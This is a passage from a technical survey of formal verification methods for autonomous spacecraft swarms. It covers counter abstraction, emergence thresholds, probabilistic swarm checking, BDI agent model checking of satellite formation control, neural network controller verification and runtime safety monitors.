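A thousand ANTS leaders, each with three possible states, have 3¹⁰⁰⁰ joint states. Counting the agents in each state, as in the foraging model, instead of tracking each agent reduces these to 1,002 × 1,001 / 2 = 501,501 possible combinations of counts. A computer can search that many easily, but the number grows with the swarm, so a model that covers every swarm size would need infinitely many states.

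Counter abstraction goes further. In the version that Kouvaros and Lomuscio used for the alpha algorithm, the model records only which states have at least one agent in them. With three states, there are seven possible non-empty sets of occupied states, whether the swarm has a thousand leaders or a billion.

Their abstract model keeps the m agents that the property mentions in full detail and replaces all the others with one abstract agent, whose state is the set of states those others occupy. Suppose the other leaders occupy {communicating, reasoning}, and one of the communicating leaders starts processing data. The set becomes {reasoning, processing} if that leader was the only one communicating, and {communicating, reasoning, processing} if it wasn't. The model doesn't record how many agents are in each state, so it has to allow both outcomes.

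Like the abstractions in the first section, this model includes every behavior of the real system, so a property that holds on every abstract run holds in every swarm with more than m agents. A swarm of exactly m agents needs a separate check. This reasoning works only for properties about all runs. It can't establish that it is always possible for a worker to reach sleep mode, because the abstract runs that lead to sleep might all be ones that no real swarm can follow.

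A failure in the abstract model may be a false alarm, so it doesn't prove that any real swarm would fail. Suppose all n craft in a swarm arrive with their sails furled, and one craft opens its sail at each step. All the sails are open after n steps. In the abstract model, the set goes from {furled} to {furled, open} and can stay there forever, because the model doesn't track how many craft are still furled. The property "eventually every sail is open" therefore fails in the abstract model, although it is true of every real swarm.

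### The alpha algorithm at every size

When the abstract check fails, Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for a cutoff, a number c such that the answer for c agents also holds for every larger swarm. Their program compares the abstract model with a real swarm of c agents. If the real swarm can reproduce all the model's relevant behaviour, c is a cutoff, and the program only has to check swarms of up to c agents. Some swarms have no cutoff, and for those the search may never end.

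A test of this method used the alpha algorithm, in which a robot turns back when it loses contact with the others, on a 5 × 5 grid with a radio range of one square. The abstract check failed. The program then took about nine minutes to establish that 3 is a cutoff, and 15 seconds to find that three robots can violate the property. So no swarm of three or more robots is guaranteed to keep regaining contact. Checking five robots directly took 197 seconds, and the check for seven timed out.

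The counterexample is much like the one in the previous section. Two robots set off east from the same square while a third sets off west, and the third ends up following the pair forever. Any number of extra robots can join the pair, so the same failure can occur in every larger swarm.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio give the threshold α as 2, but their robots seem to count themselves as neighbours, which would make this the same setting as α = 1 in the previous section. If each robot needed two other robots as neighbours, two robots could never be in contact, yet the paper reports that a swarm of two passes.

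The result also doesn't show how likely the failure is. If 40 robots each choose one of four directions at random, the chance that 39 go one way and the other goes the opposite way is about 1 in 10²². The swarm may lose a robot in more likely ways, but in this kind of proof a run that would never happen in practice counts the same as one that would happen every day.

### A formal definition of emergence

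Some properties need a minimum number of members, which makes "true at every size" the wrong requirement. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore define a property φ as emergent if there is a number t such that

S(n) ⊨ φ for every n ≥ t

The number t is called an emergence threshold, and it doesn't have to be the smallest such number. A program can check whether a property meets this definition, but the definition leaves out the surprise that people usually associate with emergence. For example, "Every robot always has a heading" counts as emergent because it is true of every swarm.

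Kouvaros and Lomuscio find the threshold in three steps. They first build an abstract model much like the one for the alpha algorithm, except that all agents act at the same moment. Each transition's label lists the individual moves that at least one agent makes.

The second step is to write out all the possible runs of this model as a tree and prune it. Runs can loop forever, so the tree would otherwise be infinite. The procedure cuts a run off before the same cycle has repeated d + 1 times, where d is the depth to which temporal operators are nested in φ. Further repetitions don't affect whether a formula with that nesting depth is true.

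The last step is to count how many agents each remaining run needs. For each state and each step, the procedure compares the number of different moves out of the state with the number of different moves into it one step earlier. If there are more moves out, it adds the difference:

extra agents = max(0, moves out − moves in)

For example, suppose the ANTS leaders all start in the communicating state and, at every step, at least one leader makes each possible move. A communicating leader can go to any of the three states, so the first step needs three leaders. At the second step, communicating and reasoning each have one move in and three out, so each needs two more leaders. Processing has one move in and two out, because a leader can't go directly from processing to communicating, so it needs one more. The total is now eight, which is also the number of different two-step routes. Each later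 step adds one more leader, so without pruning the total would grow forever. The threshold is the largest total for any run in the pruned tree, plus m.

The property φ either holds for all swarms at or above the threshold size t or fails for all of them, so an ordinary model checker can determine which by checking the swarm of exactly t agents.

### The Beta algorithm

Beta is Nembrini's improved version of alpha. In beta, a robot also uses information about its neighbours' neighbours. When it loses contact with another robot, it counts how many of its remaining neighbours can still detect the lost one. If fewer than β can, it turns back. If it doesn't turn back but has gained neighbours, it turns left or right at random. Otherwise, it drives on.

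Kouvaros and Lomuscio asked whether every robot knows that, from some point on, it will always be connected to every other robot, directly or through a chain of neighbours. For a 5 × 5 arena and a range of one square, they calculated a threshold of 16. They state that model checking would show the property to be false for 16 robots. The property then also fails for every larger swarm, so permanent aggregation is not an emergent property of Beta.

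This case is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence about Beta. Kouvaros and Lomuscio had not yet implemented the procedure, and 16 robots, each with 25 possible squares and four headings, have 10³² joint states before anything else is modelled. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also set β to 0. Read literally, the condition "fewer than β" could then never be met, so the robots would never turn back and would be unlikely to stay together. The rule may have been meant as "β or fewer".

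The result for large swarms also depends on letting robots share a square. Separating one group of robots from another on this wrap-around grid takes at least eight empty squares. If each square could hold only one robot, the grid would hold at most 25, and a swarm of 18 or more would leave at most seven squares empty, so it would always be connected and the property would hold.

### Why this procedure always gives an answer

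The general problem is undecidable, but this procedure always finishes with a correct answer because of a limit on what the robots can sense. In these models, a robot can tell which actions its neighbours perform, but not how many neighbours perform each one. An extra robot can therefore copy every step of an existing one without any other robot noticing, so adding robots can add possible behaviours but never remove any. A formula of limited depth can distinguish only finitely many kinds of behaviour, so beyond some number of robots no new kinds appear.

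The two-counter machine doesn't work in such a swarm because adding one to a counter requires exactly one agent to change state, and these robots can't tell one agent from two that do the same thing at the same moment. Using the threshold and checking every smaller size separately could solve the full parameterised problem for these swarms.

### Swarms that act at random

Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, extended the idea to robots that choose their actions at random, for properties with a deadline. In a large enough swarm, every action possible at a given step will almost certainly be taken by at least one robot. They therefore use an abstract model in which all possible actions occur, and calculate the probability y that the property holds in it. If the property must hold with probability at least x, and y is greater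 than x, the property is emergent. The threshold is a number of robots large enough that, with probability at least x/y, every possible route has at least one robot on it.

They tested this on robots that cover a wrap-around grid by always moving to the neighbouring square with the fewest recorded visits, choosing at random when there is a tie. All the robots start on the same square. The deadline is the shortest possible, just enough for one robot to reach the farthest square. These are the calculated thresholds:

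| Required probability that the swarm visits every square | 3 × 3 grid, two moves | 5 × 5 grid, four moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 robots | 70 robots |
| 0.50 | 20 | 85 |
| 0.75 | 26 | 105 |
| 0.95 | 38 | 145 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 183 |

These numbers are sufficient but probably higher than necessary, because the swarm can visit every square without using every route. On a 10 × 10 grid, the program took 3.9 seconds to show that the property was emergent at a probability of 0.25, but ran out of time before it found the threshold.

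In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, Lomuscio and Pirovano (2019) returned to sets of occupied states for properties without a deadline. They proved that, in one model of foraging robots, a swarm of any size has at most a 0.5 probability of bringing home two items of food within six time steps. This result limits how well the swarm can do but doesn't guarantee that it will do well.

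Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, a longer version from 2022, also gives upper bounds on the probability of failure. In its example, any number of transmitters send messages over four radio channels while any number of jammers interfere. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 on a clear channel and 0.3 on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one message per round. The probability of failing to deliver six messages is at most 0.19 in 25 rounds and 0.0026 in 45 rounds. The 25-round bound matches a simple calculation that assumes one attempt per round on a jammed channel. Because this worst case is so simple, the bound can cover any number of jammers.

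In another of their examples, a swarm performs worse as it grows. Robots drive along a track and should stop between 19 and 21 units from the start. Some have sensors, which can be wrong by up to two units. These robots stop when their sensors read 20 or more, and signal the robots without sensors to stop too. At 18 units, each sensor has a 20 per cent chance of reading 20 and triggering a false signal. With seven robots that have sensors, the chance of at least one false signal at that point is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79 per cent. For an unlimited number of robots, the abstract model gives a probability of 1 that a robot without a sensor stops in the wrong place.

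### Faulty robots and majority votes

To account for faulty robots, Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, add faults to the template and check all swarms in which one robot in every λ may be faulty. In their study of the alpha algorithm, a faulty robot could get stuck in one direction, fail to detect neighbours, or stay in the wrong mode of motion. They found that the healthy robots always regain contact if one robot in four is faulty, but may not if one in three is.

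This result seems to differ from the earlier one, that alpha can fail with no faults at all, because the robots start in different directions. In the fault study, every direction of travel is represented among the robots at the start, whereas in the earlier counterexample they set off in only two. A designer who can't arrange for every direction to be represented shouldn't rely on the one-in-four figure.

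That figure is also not directly comparable with the expected losses of ANTS. When an asteroid destroys a craft, it stops transmitting and the swarm just gets smaller. A faulty craft keeps moving and transmitting, so it can mislead the others, like the robot with broken wheels that held its swarm in place.

Voting needs another kind of abstraction, because the outcome depends on the size of the majority. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016), in *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, record the approximate fraction of robots in each state, not just whether the state is occupied. In their example, robots choose between two sites, and site A is twice as good as site B. Each robot repeatedly adopts the majority opinion among 25 others, and it spends twice as long promoting A as it would promoting B. The check took about five seconds and confirmed that the swarm always ends up agreeing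 on A.

The proof assumes that the swarm is much larger than 25 and always behaves as it would on average. The result also can't hold for every starting split. If only one robot in ten favours A, the chance that at least 13 of 25 neighbours do is about 1 in 6 million, so practically every robot would choose B at the first vote. The check presumably covered a narrower range of starting splits than the paper's definitions allow.

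### How well the assumptions fit ANTS

The differences between ANTS's leaders, messengers and about ten kinds of worker are a fairly small problem, because the 2022 method by Lomuscio and Pirovano allows several types of agent, with any number of each. Learning is more difficult. A template fixes an agent's rules in advance, so the modeller has to include everything a craft might learn in its state. A leader that stores one yes-or-no fact about each of 80 asteroids has 3 × 2⁸⁰ states, and the number of sets of such states is 2 raised to that power. Counter abstraction avoids an explosion as the number of agents grows, but runs into one as the number of states per agent grows. Even for foraging robots, the 2019 program ran out of time when food could be three steps away and robots searched for up to four.

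The arena is also a poor model of space. A lost robot on a small wrap-around grid can meet the swarm again by driving on, while a spacecraft that drifts away from an asteroid keeps getting farther away. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also acknowledge that their method can't examine collision avoidance, because an unlimited number of robots in a finite arena have to share squares.

The emergence procedure assumes that all agents act at the same time, which is doubtful for spacecraft with slow radio links. The methods that let agents act at different times may end without an answer.

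Finally, these proofs allow any number of agents, but the number stays fixed throughout a run. Even if someone proved that ANTS has an emergence threshold of 200 for some useful property, the proof might not apply after losses, which should leave 300 to 400 of the 1,000 craft. It would cover a swarm that starts with 300 craft in a permitted starting state, but a swarm of 1,000 that has shrunk to 300 may be in a state that no swarm starting with 300 can reach. A modeller could add "destroyed" as a state, but would then have to limit how many craft enter it, since few useful properties hold if every craft can be destroyed. The modeller would also have to compare the threshold with the size of the group doing the work. The original proposal put about a dozen craft at each asteroid, fewer than the 16 robots in the Beta example.

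### Theorem proving for any number

A theorem prover can treat the number of agents as a variable, so one proof covers teams of every size. The usual tool is an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step. The takeover rule in the first section could leave a team with two rulers. Suppose instead that a worker takes over only after receiving votes from more than half of the team's n craft, and each craft votes only once per vacancy. Two winners would need more than n votes between them, but there are only n. So the team can never elect two rulers for the same vacancy, whatever n is and however late the messages arrive.

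The invariants here are that no craft has voted twice and that every newly elected ruler has more than n/2 votes. They guarantee safety, but not that a ruler will be elected. If half the team has been destroyed, no worker can collect enough votes, and the team stays without a ruler. Proving that a replacement is always elected would require assuming that more than half the craft survive, the opposite of what the ANTS designers expected.

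Finding the argument is usually the hard part. In 2008, Kingston, Beard and Holt proposed a way for drones to share the patrol of a perimeter when they can exchange information only when they meet. They also gave limits on how long the drones could take to settle into an even patrol, based on conjectured worst cases. Model checking of teams of fixed size later exposed a mistaken assumption about the starting conditions. According to *A Mechanized Proof of Bounded Convergence Time* (2022), the error invalidated the proof for the full algorithm and cast doubt on the proof for a simpler version, in which the perimeter and the number of drones don't change. Jeremy Avigad and Floris van Doorn then wrote a new proof by hand for the simpler version, covering any number of drones, and the 2022 study carried it out in the theorem prover ACL2 to rule out hidden assumptions.

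The full algorithm is harder. *Progress on a perimeter surveillance problem* (Avigad and van Doorn, 2020) proves the exact limit for its second phase, but makes only partial progress towards an upper limit for the first, in which the drones still have to learn how the team is arranged. A swarm that keeps losing members would have to go through the first phase repeatedly.

Theorem provers can also show that a task is impossible. *Impossibility of Gathering, a Certification* (2014) uses the prover Coq to show that no fixed rule can always bring an even number of identical robots together at one point. Two robots that see the same scene from opposite sides make the same decision. If the rule takes each robot to the other's position, they may move at the same moment and swap places. If it takes them anywhere else, they may move one at a time and stay apart. A larger even number can start as two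 equal stacks and behave like two robots. *Certified Universal Gathering in $R^2$ for Oblivious Mobile Robots* (2016) gives a Coq proof that one algorithm gathers any number of robots from any starting arrangement except two equal stacks. These robots have no memory but, unlike ANTS craft, they can see all the others.

### Proofs written with AI

Language models are well suited to searching for invariants, because a wrong guess does no harm if a proof checker rejects it. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) uses a language model to guide proofs in TLA+, a language for describing systems with many processes, and tests this approach partly on invariants of distributed protocols. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) combines language models with IC3, a model-checking algorithm that builds an invariant piece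 by piece from failed attempts.

Another approach is to have a program invent the protocol as well. *Learning Provably Correct Distributed Protocols Without Human Knowledge* (2026) does this with a learning system, but finding a single protocol that works for any number of processes remained difficult. The researchers suggest that language models could make that generalisation. In their experiments, GPT and Gemini models found a known protocol for reaching agreement, but often needed people to supply counterexamples on a harder problem, in which the processes must all carry out a transaction or all cancel it. The paper appeared in January 2026, and newer models may well need less help.

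All three works concern computers that exchange messages, so they are more likely to help verify the election of a new ruler than the craft's movements around an asteroid.

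## Verifying the decisions of a single spacecraft, including learned ones

The swarm models in the last two sections reduce each craft to a short list of states. A real craft runs a program that takes in information and decides what to do, along with lower-level control software that fires the thrusters and points the antennas. Engineers can model both together as a hybrid automaton, in which quantities such as fuel pressure vary continuously within each discrete state. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) argues that such models scale badly as the decisions become more complicated. It verifies only the decision-making program and leaves the continuous part to other methods.

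This changes the property. "Nothing bad ever happens", or G ¬bad, becomes

G B_a ¬bad

The formula means that craft a always believes that nothing bad is happening. A belief here is a statement stored in the craft's program. Unlike the knowledge operator K, the belief operator B allows that statement to be false. The aim is to show that the craft never deliberately chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. We can expect little more of a human operator who has only instruments to rely on.

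### Running the agent's own code

Dennis and colleagues write the decision-making program as a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer supplies plans, each with a trigger, conditions on the agent's beliefs, and a list of actions.

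Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker for such programs, built on Java PathFinder. It needs no model of the agent because it runs the agent's real code and backtracks to try every alternative. Only the agent's surroundings need a model, which Dennis and colleagues deliberately keep crude. Whenever the agent acts, AJPF tries every combination of the listed beliefs and messages that could arrive next. Some combinations make little sense, such as a car's driver braking and accelerating at once, although a faulty sensor could report that.

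A layer of software between the sensors and the agent turns readings into beliefs, so an engineer can find the possible beliefs by reading that layer's code. Dennis and colleagues limited the search by letting the inputs change only when the agent acts, which treats its reasoning as taking no time. AJPF is still in use, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it partly because the checking happens before operation and so doesn't slow the agent down.

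### A satellite with a broken thruster

One of the programs that Dennis and colleagues checked controls a satellite that has to take up a position in a formation. Each thruster has two fuel lines. If the output pressure of a thruster falls below a threshold, the layer between sensors and agent adds the belief that the thruster is broken. One of the agent's plans then reads, slightly simplified:

+broken(x) : {B repairable(x), ¬B aborted, ¬B fixed(x)} ← change_line(x)

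This plan means "when you come to believe that thruster x is broken, and you believe it is repairable, and you don't believe that you have given up or that x has just been fixed, switch its fuel line." A thruster counts as repairable if it is on its first line. Together with three other plans, this gives the following behaviour:

| What the agent already believes | What it does when thruster x is reported broken |
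|---|---|
| x is on its first fuel line | Switches to the spare line |
| x is not on its first line | Gives up the manoeuvre, tells the leader and turns off its thrusters |
| x is on its first line but has just been fixed | Gives up the manoeuvre, tells the leader and turns off its thrusters |
| It has already given up | Deletes any note that x is fixed |

The requirement is that every report of a broken thruster leads to a switch or to giving up:

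G (reported(x) → F (switched(x) ∨ aborted))

The four rows cover every combination of beliefs, so the agent always meets the requirement. The team added the last two rows after model checking revealed that those plans were missing. They had already tested the program in simulation, with a "gremlin" that inserted hardware failures, and on model satellites in a laboratory. Neither test had exposed the missing plans, which matter only when information changes very quickly.

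The result establishes what the agent will choose given its beliefs, but not whether those beliefs are true. If the pressure sensor sticks at zero, the agent will switch a healthy thruster to its spare line, read zero again, and report a failure that never happened. Farrell and colleagues point out more generally that replacing sensor data with true-or-false statements means the sensors' correctness has to be checked separately.

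Dennis and colleagues deal with this by writing the missing facts as explicit assumptions. To prove that a satellite with a broken x thruster eventually believes it is holding its position, they assumed four things:

- A request for a route always produces one.
- Following the route always brings the satellite to believe it has arrived.
- After a switch of fuel line, the agent eventually stops believing that the thruster is broken.
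- A broken thruster never forces the agent to give up.

The third assumption is weaker than it looks. After a switch, the software layer withdraws the belief "broken" and restores it only if the next reading is still low. An empty spare line would therefore briefly satisfy this assumption, and only the fourth assumption rules out this case. Readers can see this weakness because the assumptions are stated next to the result rather than inside a model.

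Engineers can then try to prove the assumptions by other means. In the cruise-control example, Loos and others had already proved that cars don't collide if they accelerate only when a distance formula allows it. Verification with AJPF showed that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together, the two results rule out a collision, provided that the car evaluates the formula correctly.

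### Satellites in formation

The formation study had one leader, which assigns positions in a line or a square, and four followers. These are the main checks, run on a dual-core laptop:

| Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite with no faults eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
| The same satellite, if any thruster can fail, eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
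| The same satellite, if only thruster x can fail and the four assumptions hold, eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min |
| The leader eventually believes the line is complete, if every follower responds | 1,381 | 18 min |
| The leader never believes it has given two followers the same position | 1,563 | 11 min |
| A follower tells the leader it is in position only if it believes so | 472 | 3 min |
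| The leader can change the formation from a square to a line, if every follower responds | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |

The second check covered about 3.5 states per second. The model of five robots by Trinh and colleagues had slightly more states but took half a second to check. AJPF is slower because it has to run the agent's program to find each new state. The number of inputs also matters. The second check allowed eight beliefs, each present or absent, so up to 256 combinations could follow each action. The first check had only four. When Dennis and colleagues tried to include failures of all three thrusters in the third check, the model became too large to build in a reasonable time.

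One published formula is weaker than its description. The leader should never assign one follower to two positions, but the formula only rules out a follower on the left being *both* in the middle and on the right. A leader that assigned the same follower to the left and the middle would still satisfy it. Changing the "and" to "or" would correct the formula, and the team may have checked the correct version and misprinted it.

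The formation checks also left out thruster failures, corrupted messages and unknown senders. The assumption that every follower responds would often be false in ANTS, given its expected losses.

### Combining the guarantees of separate agents

None of these checks covers the leader and the followers together. When checked separately, the leader's program had 1,381 states and the followers' shared program had 472. A joint model of the leader and four followers could have up to 1,381 × 472⁴ states, or about 7 × 10¹³.

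Assume-guarantee reasoning connects the separate results. Each agent's guarantee holds under an assumption about the others, and a logical proof then shows that the others' guarantees supply it. For the line formation, the argument runs as follows:

1. The leader sends each follower a position and an order to form up.
2. The radio delivers the messages (an assumption).
3. A follower that receives them eventually reports that it is in position, if its route planning and flying succeed.
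4. The radio delivers the reports (an assumption).
5. A leader that hears from every follower eventually believes the line is complete.

AJPF checked the third and fifth steps. The conclusion is still only that the leader believes the line is complete. To conclude that the line exists, someone must also prove that a follower is where it believes it is.

The argument works because the leader acts without waiting for anyone. It would fail if the leader gave the order only after every follower reported ready, and each follower reported ready only after the order. AJPF could still correctly prove that the leader eventually gives the order if all followers eventually report ready, and that a follower eventually reports ready if the leader eventually gives the order. But each result depends on the other's conclusion, so both would hold even if every craft waited forever.

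Circular assumptions can be sound for safety properties. Suppose two craft fly in neighbouring corridors, and we have proved that each will stay in its own corridor for one more step if the other has stayed in its own so far. If both start inside their corridors, neither can be the first to leave, so neither ever leaves. This argument relies on there being a first step at which the property is violated, which is not the case for liveness properties.

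### Bounding what a neural network can do

A BDI agent's plans are short enough to read. ANTS craft were also meant to learn, and much of today's learned control uses neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with no readable plans. A typical neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. Such a network has infinitely many possible inputs, so instead of testing each one, a verifier can calculate limits on the output for a whole region of inputs.

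For example, a small network might set a spacecraft's braking thrust from its sideways velocity v, which lies between −1 and 1. It has two neurons, max(0, v) and max(0, −v), and the thrust is their sum. The simplest verification method computes a range for each neuron separately. Both ranges are 0 to 1, so the method bounds the thrust between 0 and 2. It therefore can't prove that the thrust stays within a limit of 1.5, even though the thrust never exceeds 1, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two neurons are never both active.

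If the verifier splits the region at v = 0, the first neuron is always zero in the lower half and the second is always zero in the upper half, so the thrust is at most 1 in each. The verifier can also bound each neuron by a straight line instead of a number. For v between −1 and 1, max(0, v) is never more than (1 + v)/2, and max(0, −v) is never more than (1 − v)/2. These two bounds add up to 1, so the thrust is again at most 1. Modern verifiers combine both methods.

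Splitting also increases the computation needed, because each neuron that could be either active or zero may double the number of cases. A network with 40 such neurons has up to 2⁴⁰ cases, about a trillion. The verification problem is NP-complete for networks of this type, so no known method is fast on all of them.

A spacecraft uses its neural network repeatedly, and each output changes the next input. The verifier can make a copy of the network for every time step, but 50 copies of a 40-neuron network contain 2,000 neurons. Or it can work forward step by step, calculating a set that is certain to contain every state the craft could be in (a reachable set, which the next section explains). The errors in this set compound, so if each step makes it 10 per cent too wide, it is about 45 times too wide after 40 steps.

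Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, bound the network and the physics together across many steps, and split whichever neuron or state variable seems likely to tighten the bounds most. They compared their tool with five others on a standard set of 12 problems. It certified a controller for a spacecraft's orientation over 30 steps in 3.5 seconds. On two-dimensional docking over 40 steps, neither their tool nor any of the three others that support the problem reached a conclusion. Either the calculated sets were too loose or the tools failed, so this result doesn't show that the docking controller is unsafe.

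### Learned controllers that dock

Researchers have proved learned docking controllers correct with another method, Lyapunov barrier certificates. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) studied a 12-kilogram spacecraft that approaches another in two dimensions, with up to one newton of thrust in each direction. The craft must end up in a 0.7-metre square around its target and obey a speed limit that falls as it gets closer, from 22 centimetres per second at 10 metres to about 20 at the target.

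Training alone produced erratic results. In 4,000 simulated runs for each design, a network with two layers of 32 neurons always docked but kept to the speed limit in only 5 per cent of runs. A network with two layers of 64 neurons docked and kept to the limit in every run, but the simulations do not prove that it always will.

The team therefore trained a second network, a certificate V, which gives every state a number. V has to meet three conditions:

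- At every starting state, V is at most β.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, one step of the controller lowers V by at least ε.
- At every unsafe state, V is at least α, which is greater than β.

If V starts at or below β, it can only decrease, so the craft never reaches an unsafe state. V can't decrease forever, so the craft must eventually reach the goal. The verifier has to check only one step, however long the approach takes. When it finds a state that breaks a condition, the team adds that state and its neighbours to the training data and retrains both networks.

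This worked only with a small controller, which had two layers of 20 neurons. Even so, Mandal and colleagues could not obtain a single certificate within 12 hours for a starting area more than 6 metres across. They then trained a chain of five controllers, each of which brings the craft into the area covered by the previous one. This extended the proof to an area 22 metres across, in about 5.7 hours. The proof gives no useful deadline because ε was one ten-millionth, so V could take ten million steps to fall by 1, although similar networks docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

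*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) compares approaches on the same docking problem and reports that certificates guaranteed both safety and arrival, while reachable sets guaranteed neither. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes work with Stanford on such a network. It calls the proofs state of the art but limited to systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple physics.

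Later work makes the learned part easier to check. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) adds a neural network's correction to a conventional docking controller and bounds how far thrust disturbances can push the craft off course. Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, leave neural networks out of the flight software. Language models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 propose the numbers in a simple control formula, together with a certificate. A program checks each certificate, and the best designs also have proofs in the theorem prover Lean.

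This approach worked for docking, pursuit of a moving target and orientation control. On docking and pursuit, the strongest language models beat the standard classical methods in every run, but a classical optimiser that also tuned its certificates closed most of the gap. Checking candidates during the search mattered more than what proposed them. In one docking experiment, a search that kept certified candidates found new certified designs in every run. The same search without that rule found none, and a later attempt to certify the 9,399 controllers it produced succeeded for only two.

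The language model isn't used in flight, so nobody has to verify it. Jain and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which language models steered spacecraft in the video game Kerbal Space Program. A comparable proof for a language model that steers a spacecraft seems far off, since the methods above took hours on networks with a few dozen neurons and a language model has billions of parameters.

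### Several neural agents

All of these docking results concern one controlled craft. With several craft, the verifier needs a copy of the network for each craft at each step. If each network has 40 neurons, verifying ten craft over 50 steps involves 20,000 neurons. Splitting the state space is harder still, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of craft. Dividing each of a craft's four state variables into ten intervals gives 10⁴ regions for one craft and 10⁴⁰ for ten.

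Assume-guarantee reasoning can avoid this problem. The verifier checks one craft and assumes only that the others stay within agreed limits. The pursuit result by Jain and colleagues has this form, because the pursuer's proof covers every thrust the target could apply up to a maximum. A swarm could use the same argument, but a craft that treats its partners as opponents has to keep a much larger distance from them than if it could rely on them to cooperate.

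### Learning after launch

A proof about a neural network applies only to that network's exact parameters. Further training changes them, so the new controller needs a new proof, even though it may well be safe. Producing that proof on a one-kilogram craft is hard, since Mandal and colleagues used a cluster of computers for theirs. In ANTS, each craft would soon have learned something different and so would need its own proof. A BDI agent that acquires a new plan must also be verified again. Dennis and colleagues hope that agents will one day check new plans themselves, but had taken only first steps towards this.

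A craft can keep its old controller until a new one has passed verification. If the new one fails, retraining it is risky. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that retraining changes a controller everywhere and may introduce new failures. Their method repairs controllers that divide the possible states into cells and choose one action for each cell. When verification finds a danger, the method looks for another action in the cell where it occurs. If none helps, it goes back a step and looks for an action that stays safe for one step longer, and so on. It changes only the cells it needs to, then verifies the repaired controller. The method repaired unsafe controllers for docking and for two kinds of driving.

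### Monitors that check each decision

Another option is to leave the learned controller unverified and put a monitor between it and the thrusters. The monitor checks each proposed action against fixed rules and replaces any that breaks them with a safe one. As Farrell and colleagues note, only the monitor then needs verifying, so the controller can keep learning without invalidating the proof.

The rules have to look more than one step ahead because the craft can't stop immediately. With one newton of thrust, the 12-kilogram docking craft needs 6 metres to stop from one metre per second, so a monitor that intervened one metre from the target would be too late. Kresse and colleagues give this as their reason for not simply blocking actions whose next state is unsafe.

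Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, propose a monitor for CubeSats, small satellites built from standard 10-centimetre units. Such a satellite may be out of contact for 86 minutes of every 96-minute orbit. The monitor would check each action proposed by an onboard neural network against six rules:

- The solar panels supply at least 0.5 watts more than the satellite uses.
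- The temperature is between −20 and 70 °C.
- The probability of a collision is below 1 in 10,000.
- The battery is at least 20 per cent full.
- The risk of memory errors from radiation is below a threshold.
- The network's uncertainty about its own output is below a threshold.

An action that breaks a rule is either blocked or replaced by a safe default, depending on how serious the violation is. The basic idea is sound because the rules are short, engineers can read them, and they don't depend on how the network was trained, but the details have serious problems.

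In the proposal's worked example, the satellite is three minutes from entering the Earth's shadow when the network selects the task of analysing images for wildfires. The panels supply 4.20 watts and the satellite would use 4.22, so the task would break the power rule. The monitor postpones it by six minutes, to what Barma and colleagues call the "post-eclipse" period. But the satellite would then be three minutes into the shadow, with no solar power. Every action would break the power rule there, including doing nothing, because the satellite always uses some power.

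The battery rule, by contrast, is too permissive because it checks the charge only at the moment of the decision. A satellite at 21 per cent passes even if the action would drain the battery a minute later.

Barma and colleagues also prove that the monitor's running time depends only on the number of rules, not on the size of the neural network. This is true of the final comparisons, but to measure the network's uncertainty, the monitor has to run the network 20 times, which takes longer for a larger network. An action is approved only if it passes all six rules, so the "explainability score" that accompanies each approved action is always 1 and therefore uninformative.

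The proposal adds seven properties in temporal logic and states that two standard tools, Z3 and NuSMV, verified them, but it includes neither the model nor the output. At least one property, which requires the satellite to report every anomaly to the ground within two orbits, can't follow from the six rules, because they only reject actions and can't make a transmission happen.

Barma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested nothing on hardware and considered only one satellite. Their collision rule relies on a public catalogue of objects orbiting the Earth, and the asteroid belt has no such catalogue. Even with a catalogue, two spacecraft in a swarm could collide if they approved manoeuvres at the same moment, because each would have checked its manoeuvre against the other's old course.

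## Verifying motion and preventing collisions

A grid model can't show whether two craft collide, because it records their positions only at each step. Suppose two craft fly towards each other at 10 metres per second each, and the model advances in steps of five seconds. If they are 50 metres apart at one step, they will have passed through each other and be 50 metres apart again at the next. The formula G ¬collide(i, j) holds at every step, although the craft hit each other halfway between these two. The grids in earlier sections are even less useful for detecting collisions, because Dixon and colleagues allowed at most one robot per square, which rules out most collisions by assumption, while Kouvaros and Lomuscio let robots share squares.

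Shorter time steps and smaller grid cells soon make the model unmanageably large. A cubic kilometre contains a billion one-metre cells. With 20 possible speeds along each of three axes, one craft has 8 trillion possible states and two have about 6 × 10²⁵.

### Modes and continuous motion

A hybrid system combines discrete modes with continuous motion, so it doesn't need the grid. A spacecraft might have the modes "coast" and "brake". In each mode, differential equations determine how its position and velocity change. A transition between modes has a condition, such as "the nearest craft is less than 100 metres away", and may reset some of the variables.

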